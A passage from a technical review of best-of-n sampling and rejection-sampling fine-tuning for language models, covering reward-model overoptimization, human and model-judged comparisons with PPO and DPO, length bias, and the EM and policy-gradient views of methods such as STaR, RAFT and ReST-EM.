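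Wang and colleagues extend the idea by tuning the reference policy's influence as well. Their target policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^α × exp(βr(x, y))

Here α and β are weights, unrelated to the coefficients in the overoptimization curves. An α above 1 favours responses that are already likely under the reference policy, which the paper calls tempering. β sets how strongly the policy favours responses with high proxy reward, and it can be zero or negative. To approximate this policy, the method runs soft best-of-n, weighting each response by exp((α − 1) log π_ref + βr). It learns α and β from a few hundred prompts with known gold rewards by increasing the average gold reward step by step. The same procedure can combine several models, each with its own weight.

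Wang and colleagues used answer correctness, rather than a simulated judge, as the gold reward in both of their main tests. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model answered multiple-choice science questions, with an artificial proxy whose accuracy the researchers could set. Sampling from the model alone was right 63.4% of the time, and always taking its most likely answer was right 66.1% of the time. When the proxy was accurate, the tuned policy followed it. As the proxy got worse, the tuned policy's accuracy fell back toward the model's own, whereas following the proxy alone would have lowered accuracy further. A version with α fixed at 1 and β at zero or above, which Wang and colleagues regard as essentially HedgeTune, stopped using the proxy once the proxy's accuracy fell to about 40%. With negative weights allowed, the method could still learn from a very bad proxy by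 moving away from the answers the proxy favoured.

The second test used GSM8K. Four small language models scored each candidate by the probability they assigned to its text, and one of them also generated the candidates. The table shows accuracy averaged over batches of 20 to 200 candidates. In this test, the tuned method picks the candidate with the highest weighted score.

| Model generating the candidates | One sample | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Tuned weights |
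|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement over a single sample came from selection itself. Tuning the weights, which required 200 problems with known answers, added 1 to 3.5 points for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi-3.5, the strongest. A developer who has such labels has more reason to hedge when the proxy may be badly wrong than when it is merely imperfect.

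### Choosing n from limited feedback

HedgeTune needs the gold reward of every sampled response, which is rarely available outside mathematics and code. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a way to choose n when each prompt has only one response with a known outcome, such as a user's rating. They tested it on GSM8K with three reference models and two reward models.

With the weaker reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST), the average score of the selected response kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Gemma-2-2B, best-of-256 was 4.2 percentage points more accurate than a single draw, but a smaller n was 4.8 points more accurate. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small n gained about 0.3 points and best-of-256 lost 0.5. For Qwen3.5-4B, the best n was 1, and best-of-256 lost 1.5 points. Stronger reference models gained less from this reward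 model and lost more accuracy when n was too large. With a better reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, best-of-256 improved the accuracy of all three. Since accuracy was measured against the correct answers, overoptimization can't be merely an artefact of using one reward model to judge another.

The method relies on the best-of-n factor w = n u^(n−1), and unlabelled draws for the same prompt give an estimate of the quantile u. Write y for the known outcome and ŷ for a predicted outcome. The estimated quality of best-of-n is the average over prompts of

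predicted outcome of the best-of-n winner + w × (y − ŷ)

where y and ŷ refer to the response with the known outcome. The second term corrects the predictions, so the estimate stays unbiased even if they are poor.

The estimate quickly loses precision as n grows, because nearly all the weight falls on the few labelled responses that happen to rank near the top for their prompts. Schweisthal and colleagues started with 3,973 labelled prompts, but at n = 256 their estimate was only about as precise as one based on 25. The formula for w gives a similar figure, about 31.

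The experiments compared two rules for choosing n. The first picks the n with the highest estimate. The second, more cautious rule calculates a lower confidence bound on each n's improvement over a single draw, picks the n with the highest bound, and uses n = 1 if no bound is positive. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 100 random choices of which responses had labels. The last row shows the results using only w × y, without the predicted outcomes.

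| Rule | Qwen3.5-4B, weak reward model | Share of runs that lost accuracy | Gemma-2-2B, strong reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always n = 256 | −1.50 | 100% | +23.7 |
| Highest estimate | −0.82 | 73% | +22.9 |
| Highest lower bound | −0.19 | 14% | +20.6 |
| Highest lower bound, no predictions | 0.00 | 1% | +16.2 |

Caution prevented most of the harm from the weak reward model but lost some of the gain from the strong one. The 14% in the third row is well above the 5% expected for large samples at this confidence level. At n = 256, the nominal 95% confidence intervals in this setting contained the true value only 85% of the time. A developer with a few thousand labels can thus tell a helpful reward model from a harmful one fairly reliably, but shouldn't expect to find the best n precisely.

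### Where the simulated judge and people may differ

Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work that people rate text for many purposes, and a gold reward model captures only part of what they want. In real use, raters may choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs, and a proxy trained on those choices learns to repeat the mistake. This error cannot occur with a simulated judge, because its labels are correct by definition.

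On the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole answer at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48, although most people would say the sponge is right. The move from n = 10 to n = 30,000 therefore counts as an improvement on this prompt in the experiment, but a human judge would probably have considered it a loss.

Such errors may become more common as n grows. Sampling with a very large n produces unusual responses, and the gold model is a learned model that may have had nothing like them in its training data. If it makes some of the same errors as the proxy, the measured peak will be too high and may appear at too large an n. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are substantially correlated, and their gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the judge and the proxies from different model families, but models from different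 developers can still learn the same preference for long or confident answers.

Human disagreement is also hard to simulate. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. Aouad and colleagues added random noise, but this averages out with enough data, unlike a bias that many raters share, such as trusting a fluent but false explanation.

A given gain in the gold score also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in human preference. If the score rises by one standard deviation, people might prefer the new answer nearly always or only slightly more than half the time. Finding out which requires asking people to compare the new answer with the old one.

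## Comparisons judged by people and by models

Several teams have compared best-of-n with trained policies by asking people or language models which responses they prefer. Best-of-n clearly beat PPO in a 2021 study of web-based question answering, but PPO had a small lead in a 2023 study of general instructions. The studies used different tasks, reward models and judges, so the disagreement has no single explanation.

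### Human judges

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked raters to choose between the models' summaries and the ones the original posters had written. For best-of-n, they drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. They selected among these with several reward models and also with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. The preference rate peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with the reward models, and the peak was much lower.

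They also compared best-of-n with PPO. When the two had the same average reward, raters judged them about equally good, although PPO had moved farther from the supervised model in KL divergence. The team didn't publish the data for this comparison. Their list of reward-model training data includes human comparisons of PPO policies with best-of-8 (752 comparisons), best-of-64 (218) and best-of-512 (216) policies. If the finding rests on samples of this size, they could have missed a moderate difference, since 216 comparisons give a 95% margin of error of almost seven percentage points.

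Best-of-n had its clearest win a year later, in WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues first trained GPT-3 models to imitate people answering questions with a text-based browser. With the 175-billion-parameter imitation model, raters preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer 68% of the time. They preferred a model trained with PPO against the same reward model to the imitation model only 58% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates imply that raters would prefer best-of-64 to PPO about 61% of the time.

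The win rate was 68% when raters judged, but would have been up to 98.5% if the reward model had. Raters would produce a 68% win rate if they followed the reward model's ranking on about 37% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. They also agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than PPO. It used more computation per answer. Web searches are unpredictable, and with 64 attempts the system could visit many more sites and then judge what it had found. The reward model had learned mostly from answers produced by the imitation model and by best-of-n, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit than for best-of-n. PPO also needed tuning.

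Best-of-64 sampling from the PPO-trained model did little better than best-of-64 sampling from the imitation model. PPO and best-of-n optimize the same reward model, and PPO makes a model's answers less varied, so best-of-n has less to choose from.

The team therefore left PPO out of its final system. Raters preferred that system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed citations and hired new raters, who got only brief instructions, but the two kinds of answer still differed in style, so raters may have been able to tell them apart. To choose n, the team worked out how to divide a given amount of inference compute between model size and number of samples. This gave best-of-4 for a 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for a 13-billion-parameter model, and best-of-64 for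 the largest model.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested best-of-n sampling on a 52-billion-parameter model, with n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Helpfulness rose with n, as measured by Elo, a rating system from chess that converts paired comparisons into points. Their final PPO-trained model seemed about as good as best-of-64 or better, but they warn that the two results are not directly comparable.

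Bai and colleagues also found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. The top candidates in a large batch usually do, so selection among them is less reliable. The gains from PPO were also much smaller when measured by crowdworkers' choices than the reward model's scores predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the reward model. Another cause is that crowdworkers judged whole conversations, while the reward model scored single replies.

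### Language models as judges

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, used best-of-n as a strong baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. On Reddit summaries, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time and PPO's did so about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. DPO's highest win rate was also above the highest for best-of-n. On dialogue, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO did as well as best-of-128 or slightly better. Best-of-n was tested at n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128, and its win rate levelled off somewhere between 64 and 128.

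On dialogue, the researchers tested a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature with which it beat the untuned Pythia model. They therefore also used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO, arguing that both methods optimize the same reward. In WebGPT, however, the win rates of best-of-n and PPO differed by ten points with the same reward model, so DPO's result against best-of-128 is weak evidence about how it would compare with a well-tuned PPO model on dialogue.

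In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared more methods, using both people and models as judges. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers, sampled pairs of responses from it, and collected a preference for each pair, once from crowdworkers and once from simulated raters. The simulated raters were a pool of 13 combinations of prompts and settings for three OpenAI models. To imitate human inconsistency, they reversed a quarter of the simulated labels used for training. They then trained models on each set of preferences and compared the models' responses to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of similar quality.

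| Method | Win rate, simulated preferences and judges | Win rate, human preferences and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-n | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The standard errors are about 1.7 to 1.8 points. PPO leads best-of-n by 4.4 points in the human column, but this lead could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if we treat the two results as independent. The evidence that best-of-n improves on the starting model is stronger, with a gain of 6.4 points in the human column and 8.3 in the simulated one.

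The value of n in the human column is uncertain. It is 1,024 in the main results table, but another table in the paper lists a 51% human win rate for best-of-16, and according to an appendix, the best n was around 16.

Expert iteration here means a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It worked best with training data selected by best-of-16, but it scored below best-of-n in both columns. Fine-tuning on the selected responses apparently lost some of the gain from selection. Fine-tuning on the preferred response in each original pair, with no reward model, brought no improvement. A reward model can score any number of new responses, while the original data contained only two per instruction.

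### Why the results differ

PPO may have had a harder task in WebGPT than in *AlpacaFarm*. The WebGPT reward model learned mainly from the kinds of answers that best-of-n would later choose among. In *AlpacaFarm*, all the training comparisons came from the starting model, so they included neither PPO outputs nor answers selected by best-of-n. Repeated attempts may also help more when browsing than when answering from memory, because a new search can find a source that the previous one missed.

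The choice of n may also explain some of the difference. With human preferences in *AlpacaFarm*, win rates rose and then fell as n increased, so a comparison at n = 1,024 could put best-of-n past its peak. PPO also peaked, after only 40 to 80 training steps. A study that stops PPO near its peak but fixes n in advance will favour PPO.

All five studies date from 2020 to 2023 and used models far weaker than current ones. They didn't rank the two methods consistently, and their results alone can't establish which method people would prefer with today's models and reward models. A better reward model would probably help both methods. It could also change their ranking, since in GSM8K experiments by Schweisthal and colleagues, replacing the reward model could turn best-of-256 from harmful to helpful for the same language model.

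### Length and style

Both best-of-n and PPO made responses much longer in *AlpacaFarm*. With human preferences, the average response grew from 278 characters for the starting model to 479 for best-of-4, 565 for best-of-16 and 680 for best-of-128. PPO responses averaged 683 characters after 40 steps. Human raters chose the longer response 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%. Both groups also favoured responses that contained lists.

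A length preference of this size could explain a large part of the measured gain. If raters choose the longer response 62% of the time, a policy's win rate rises by 0.24 points for each additional percentage point of comparisons in which its response is longer. Best-of-n would gain the 6.4 points reported with human judges if it gave the longer response 27 percentage points more often than the starting model did. But longer responses may also win because they contain more useful information, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the gain came from a preference for length itself.

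One result in *AlpacaFarm* shows how misleading the comparison can be. Raters gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO model a win rate of 55.1%, compared with 52.9% for ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues think the likely reason is that they had asked ChatGPT to keep its responses under 1,000 characters. In AlpacaEval, a related test with a slightly different simulated judge, ChatGPT had a win rate of 89% without the limit, and the PPO model had 44%.

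Longer answers also leave more room for errors. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model answered in one sentence that the German people did. The PPO model wrote a paragraph of history that called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor, although he was chancellor of the German Empire. Dubois and colleagues say they can't tell whether training made the models more accurate.

The wording of the question can change which method a language-model judge prefers. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the prompt also asked for conciseness. The paper uses the second prompt for its main summarization results because it matched human choices better, but the human comparison did not include best-of-n.

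Stiennon and colleagues developed a way to adjust for length. They fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons, which can be written as

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ log(length of A / length of B)

Here θ_A and θ_B represent the quality of the two policies, and γ measures how much raters favour longer responses. Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted win rate at equal length. For example, if γ = 0.5 and A's responses are always twice as long as B's, a raw win rate of 60% would fall to about 51%. In the paper's data, the adjustment lowered the win rate of the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model by about five points, to roughly 65%, and removed about a third of its advantage over the supervised model.

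Adjusting for length also removes some of the real improvement if longer summaries are better because they include more of the post's main points. The raw and adjusted win rates are therefore more informative together than either is alone.

### When the judge resembles the reward model

A judge that shares the reward model's biases will miss the errors those biases cause. Stiennon and colleagues tested for a length bias using summaries that people had edited to improve them. When an edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Best-of-n with this reward model would tend to choose summaries that are too long, and a judge with the same bias would count some of these choices as improvements.

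In one test, *AlpacaFarm* used a single GPT-4 prompt both to generate preferences for training the reward model and to judge the final responses. Best-of-1024 far outperformed PPO, and overoptimization disappeared. When people supplied the preferences and judged the responses, PPO had the higher win rate and heavy selection made responses worse. Yet the GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 65% of individual pairs, about as often as another person did. A judge can therefore agree well with people on individual pairs and still rank methods incorrectly.

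The consistency of GPT-4's labels may explain this result better than shared taste does. Dubois and colleagues found that these labels were much more consistent than people's, which makes them easier for a reward model to learn. When they randomly reversed a quarter of GPT-4's labels, overoptimization returned. The noise-free simulation was unrealistic mostly because it gave best-of-n a better reward model than real human data would have.

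Human evaluation has a similar problem if the people who supplied the training preferences also judge the results. Their approval shows that the method learned what they like, but other people may like something else. Nakano and colleagues reduced this risk in the Reddit comparison by hiring new raters who had not seen the detailed instructions.

### How to set up a fair comparison

Both methods should start from the same reference policy and use the same reward model, and each should get a similar amount of tuning on prompts that don't appear in the final test. The reference policy needs tuning too. In WebGPT, adjusting the imitation model's training time and temperature closed much of the gap the team had originally seen between it and PPO.

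Temperature matters because best-of-n needs varied candidates. Dubois and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 for best-of-n and 0.7 for every other method. Stiennon and colleagues got the best single summaries at a temperature of zero, but at that setting all n candidates would be identical. Best-of-n therefore brings a net gain only if selection more than makes up for any quality lost by sampling at a higher temperature. A fair baseline is a single response sampled at the temperature that works best for single responses.

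The difference in inference compute is harder to remove, but researchers can control for it by applying best-of-n with the same n to both the reference policy and the trained policy. In the WebGPT results, PPO improved on the imitation model with a 58% win rate when each model generated one answer per question (n = 1), but it made little difference at n = 64.

The judges should be independent of the reward model and its training data, and they shouldn't know which method produced each response. The order of the two responses should be random, because Dubois and colleagues found that simulated raters often preferred the response shown first.

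Judges should also compare the two methods directly. *AlpacaFarm* compared PPO and best-of-n separately with Davinci003, using 1,610 human judgments in total. PPO's win rate was 4.4 points higher, with a standard error of 2.5 points on the difference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, those results imply that people would prefer PPO to best-of-n about 54% of the time. A direct comparison on the same 805 instructions would have used half as many judgments and had a standard error of 1.8 points.

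Even then, detecting a true preference of 54% with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,200 comparisons. These would cost less than $400 at the rate Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers. WebGPT's raters needed ten minutes per comparison to check answers against their sources, so at that pace the comparisons would take about 200 hours for a single pair of methods at a single value of n.

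## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works and what it optimizes

In *AlpacaFarm*, a model fine-tuned on responses selected by best-of-16 won fewer comparisons than best-of-n sampling did. Unlike best-of-n, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) also requires the developer to decide which responses to train on and which model to train, and some of these choices change what the training optimizes.

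### Building the training set

Lambert says the simplest way to get prompts is to reuse all those from supervised fine-tuning, though this can cause some overfitting. Good new prompts are often harder to obtain than new answers. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried generating new mathematics questions in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, but gained little or nothing, so they sampled more solutions to existing questions.

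"Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models" sampled 100 solutions for each GSM8K training question at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded those with a wrong answer or calculation. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 53 correct solutions per question on average, but these contained only about five distinct lists of equations. The paper kept one solution for each list, added the original human-written solutions and fine-tuned the pretrained model on both. Accuracy was 41.7%, compared with 35.9% for training on the human solutions alone.

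The number of distinct solutions predicted the benefit of fine-tuning better than the number of correct ones. For each training question, a 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct solutions out of 100 but fewer than three distinct ones, and fine-tuning on them brought no improvement. Removing duplicates gave slightly better results than keeping them for three of four models and made training much faster. Removing duplicates also changes what the model learns. If 40 correct solutions use one method, ten use another and three use a third, training on all of them teaches the model to prefer the first method, while keeping one of each gives the three methods equal weight.

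A higher temperature produces more varied candidates, but not always better training data. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that sampling at 0.5 or 0.7 gave worse models than taking the single most likely solution, because more of the sampled solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A verifier that checks only the final answer passes these solutions. Yuan and colleagues got good results at 0.7, perhaps because they used stronger models and also checked the calculations.

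With a reward model, it also matters whether we keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall. The table gives the scores from Lambert's earlier example, and its last three columns show how many training pairs each prompt contributes.

| Prompt | Scores | Best per prompt | Top five overall | Top five after adding 0.3 to prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
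| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adding 0.3 to every score for prompt 5 doesn't change any of the reward model's Bradley-Terry predictions, but it gives prompt 5 two training pairs instead of none and removes prompt 1's only pair. Choosing the best response for each prompt avoids this problem.

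Training then minimizes the ordinary supervised loss on the kept responses:

loss = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over the tokens of each response

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The prompt's own tokens don't count toward the loss.

After training, the developer can stop or start another round by sampling from the new model. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested repeated rounds with Google's PaLM 2 models. On MATH, three rounds reached 41.9% accuracy, while a single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a second round made test results worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH.

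Each new round can continue training the latest model or start again from the original one. Singh and colleagues found that the two options did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a programming test they had not used for training.

The samples can also come from other models. Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from several LLaMA models and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%. Singh and colleagues found that one model-written solution per question made better training data than one human-written solution to the same questions. They suggest that model-written text is closer to what the model would already produce.

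### From expert iteration to ReST-EM

Anthony and colleagues' expert iteration used a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per Hex move. They trained their network to match the share of simulations the search gave each move. This network was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the moves the search chose, although the two predicted those choices about equally well. RFT usually stores only the winning response, so it loses the comparable information about how close the other responses came.

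STaR applied the loop to reasoning in language models. Zelikman and colleagues replaced the tree search with a single attempt at each question and kept the reasoning if it led to the known answer. When the model failed, they showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and stored that reasoning without the hint. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model reached 72.5% accuracy after training with these hints and 68.8% without them. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that such hints produced many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

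In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) replaced the answer key with a reward model, so the method could also train models for open-ended dialogue. In each round they took 2,048 prompts, kept the highest-scoring response to each, and continued training the current model on those responses.

ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced later in 2023, samples a large set of responses and fine-tunes the model on it several times, raising the minimum reward for inclusion each time. Reusing the responses avoids generating new ones for each round of fine-tuning. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) reports that ReST improved machine translation on both automated metrics and human evaluation.

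Yuan and colleagues used the name RFT for a single round of sampling and training. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST into ReST-EM, which scores each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Any minimum reward between 0 and 1 then keeps the same responses, so one training stage per round is enough.

| Method | Search for each prompt | Training data | Model trained in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
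| Expert iteration | Tree search | The search's distribution over moves | New network |
| STaR | One attempt, then one with a hint | Correct solutions | Original model |
| RAFT | 8 to 32 samples | Highest-scoring response | Current model |
| ReST | Many samples, reused | Responses above a rising threshold, plus human-written ones | Current model |
| RFT (Yuan and colleagues) | 100 samples, one round | Distinct correct solutions, plus human-written ones | Original model |
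| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 samples | Up to 10 correct solutions | Original model |

### Expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues derive their method from expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is unobserved. Suppose each response is right or wrong, and let p(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x correctly. For any distribution q over correct responses,

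log p(x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ π_θ)

The two sides are equal when q is the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses. EM alternates between two steps:

1. Set q to the model's current distribution over correct responses. Sampling responses and discarding the wrong ones does this.
2. Hold q fixed and adjust the model to reduce KL(q ‖ π_θ). Supervised training on the kept responses does this.

Step 1 makes the bound equal to log p(x), and step 2 raises the bound, so the average of log p(x) over the training prompts can't fall. This guarantee assumes unlimited samples and a training step that actually raises the bound. It covers only the training prompts, so it is consistent with the drop in test results on APPS.

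This derivation gives every prompt equal weight, but a dataset containing every correct response gives easy prompts more weight because they produce more examples. To limit this, Singh and colleagues kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. The table shows the expected number of examples from 32 samples.

| Success rate | Keep every correct response | Keep at most ten | Keep one |
|---|---|---|---|
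| 5% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 28.8 | 10 | 1 |

Even with the cap, a prompt the model solves half the time contributes about six times as many examples as one it solves 5% of the time.

### Policy gradients and hard prompts

The same training step also approximates a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. For a right-or-wrong reward R, that direction is

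∇p(x) = E[R × ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the update that supervised training would make on response y. Correct responses have weight 1 and wrong ones have weight 0, so training on only the correct responses follows the policy gradient. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR departs from the policy gradient by using only the most likely solution and by taking several training steps on the same data. After the first step, the stored responses no longer come from the current model.

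GRPO also gives wrong responses negative weights. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the average update depends only on the difference between the weights of right and wrong responses. Giving right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers 0 therefore has the same average effect as giving them 0.5 and −0.5. So RFT's lack of a penalty for wrong answers, which Patel lists as a weakness, doesn't by itself change the average direction of the first step. Negative weights can still reduce the noise in the update, and the equivalence no longer holds when training takes many steps on stored responses.

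What does change that direction is how the method weights different prompts. If every correct response counts once, the first update raises the average success rate. If the developer averages over the correct responses to each prompt, or keeps just one, the update approximately raises the average *logarithm* of the success rate. This follows from

∇ log p(x) = ∇p(x)/p(x) = E[∇ log π_θ(y | x), given that y is correct]

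The logarithm multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/p, so hard prompts count for more. With M samples, however, the method has to skip any prompt for which it found no correct answer, and the multiplier becomes

[1 − (1 − p)^M] / p

The numerator is the chance of finding at least one correct answer, and the multiplier never exceeds M.

Davis and Recht show that GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, approximately raises 2 arcsin(√p) instead. Its multiplier is 1/√(p(1 − p)) when the number of samples is large. The table compares the multipliers, which would be 1 in every row if each correct response counted once. The eight-sample figures for GRPO use Davis and Recht's exact formula but omit the small constant that GRPO adds to its denominator.

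| Success rate | Logarithm, many samples | Logarithm, 8 samples | GRPO, many samples | GRPO, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 2.6 |

With many samples, the logarithm gives a prompt with a 1% success rate 50 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. With eight samples, the ratio is only about four. Unlike the logarithm, GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts the model already solves almost every time.

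Davis and Recht see no clear reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. If the model could learn to answer every prompt correctly, all of them would have the same optimum. The choice matters when improving on some prompts makes the model worse on others, or when training stops early. None of these objectives helps on a prompt that the model never solves, because every sample is wrong and the update is zero.

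### Repeated rounds with perfect imitation

Suppose a reward model scores the responses, no scores tie, and after each round the fine-tuned model exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected responses. As shown earlier, the best of n draws from the original reference policy scores below the u-quantile of that policy's rewards with probability u^n. After one round, a single draw from the fine-tuned model has the same probability of scoring below that quantile.

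In the second round, the best of n draws from the new model falls below u with probability

(u^n)^n = u^(n²)

After k rounds, the probability is u^(n^k), the same as for best-of-n^k from the original policy. Three rounds with n = 8 are therefore equivalent to best-of-512 but need only 24 draws per prompt. If the original scores are Gaussian, the average score is 1.42 standard deviations above the original mean after one round, 2.34 after two and 3.04 after three. By then, the KL divergence from the original policy is 5.2 nats.

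Errors in the reward model compound in the same way. In the earlier example with a rare, overrated response, three perfect rounds of best-of-8 would take the average gold reward from 0.54 to 0.72, then to 0.84, then back to 0.54. A developer who thinks of n = 8 as mild selection could pass the peak without noticing, because the proxy reward would rise in every round.

### Why real training falls short

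According to Anthony and colleagues, progress in each round depends on how much better the search is than the current model and how closely the new model matches the search. The calculation above assumes a perfect match, which is sometimes realistic. After training on about 400,000 positions, their Hex network won 87 of 162 games against the tree search it had learned to imitate.

Dong and colleagues' results show a larger gap. They started from a LLaMA model with an average reward of 0.77 and trained until the reward stopped rising. The table compares the trained models with best-of-n from the starting model.

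| Temperature | Samples per prompt | Best-of-n before training | One response after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.20 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.29 |

With perfect imitation, a single round of training would have matched the third column. At a temperature of 1.0 with eight samples, training took 15 to 18 rounds and still ended below it. Fifteen perfect rounds would have equaled best-of-n with n at about 35 trillion. Part of the gap may come from the sampling settings, because Dong and colleagues tested all the finished models with the same configuration.

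Several things limit how well the model imitates the winners. The training set contains only one winner for each prompt, which reveals little about the distribution of winners, so the model has to generalize from other prompts. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, even 18 rounds of 2,048 prompts would have covered less than half of the 82,147 available. Fitting the training prompts more closely doesn't necessarily help with new ones. Singh and colleagues saw accuracy on the training problems rise steadily each round, but most of the improvement on test problems came in the first round.

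Repetition can also reduce variety. Selecting among samples for a prompt achieves little if most of them are near copies, as with Yuan and colleagues' 33-billion-parameter model. This loss of variety doesn't always happen. Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned version of the larger PaLM 2 model was more likely than the original to find at least one correct solution at every number of samples they tested, although the improvement was usually largest for a single sample.

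### Sampling exactly from the tilted policy

RFT could instead choose its training data by the classical rejection sampling described earlier. This accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the response's score and r_max is the highest possible score, and the accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) states this well-known result as a lemma and notes that the sampler rejects almost everything when β is small.

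If scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a maximum four standard deviations above the mean, the sampler accepts about one draw in 33 at β = 1 and about one in 400 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the tilted policy has a KL divergence of about 2 nats and an average gain of nearly 2 standard deviations. Best-of-19 has the same KL divergence and gains 1.84 standard deviations with only 19 draws. Exact sampling also requires the highest possible score, which the developer usually doesn't know.

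*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called RSO. It draws 64 responses per prompt and applies the acceptance rule until eight are accepted, setting r_max to the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. The best remaining response is then certain to pass when tested, so the process can't stall. The accepted responses follow the tilted policy only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. The reward model then labels the better response in each of several pairs of accepted responses, and the policy trains on those preferences with a loss like DPO's instead of imitating the accepted responses.

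As β approaches zero, RSO keeps only the highest-scoring responses. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that this usual form of selection relies too heavily on the reward model because it has no regularization. That criticism is too strong when n is small, since best-of-n never multiplies a response's probability by more than n. It applies better to very large batches and many repeated rounds.

Anil and colleagues also prove a more general result about selection. If the chance of accepting a response rises with its reward, the accepted responses follow a tilted policy for some transformed reward. For best-of-n, this is the logarithm of the quantile, as before. (The paper gives the multiplier as n for this case, but its general formula gives n − 1.)

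The result also covers keeping the top K of M responses, which multiplies a response's probability by

(M/K) × Σ C(M − 1, k) u^(M−1−k) (1 − u)^k, summed over k from 0 to K − 1

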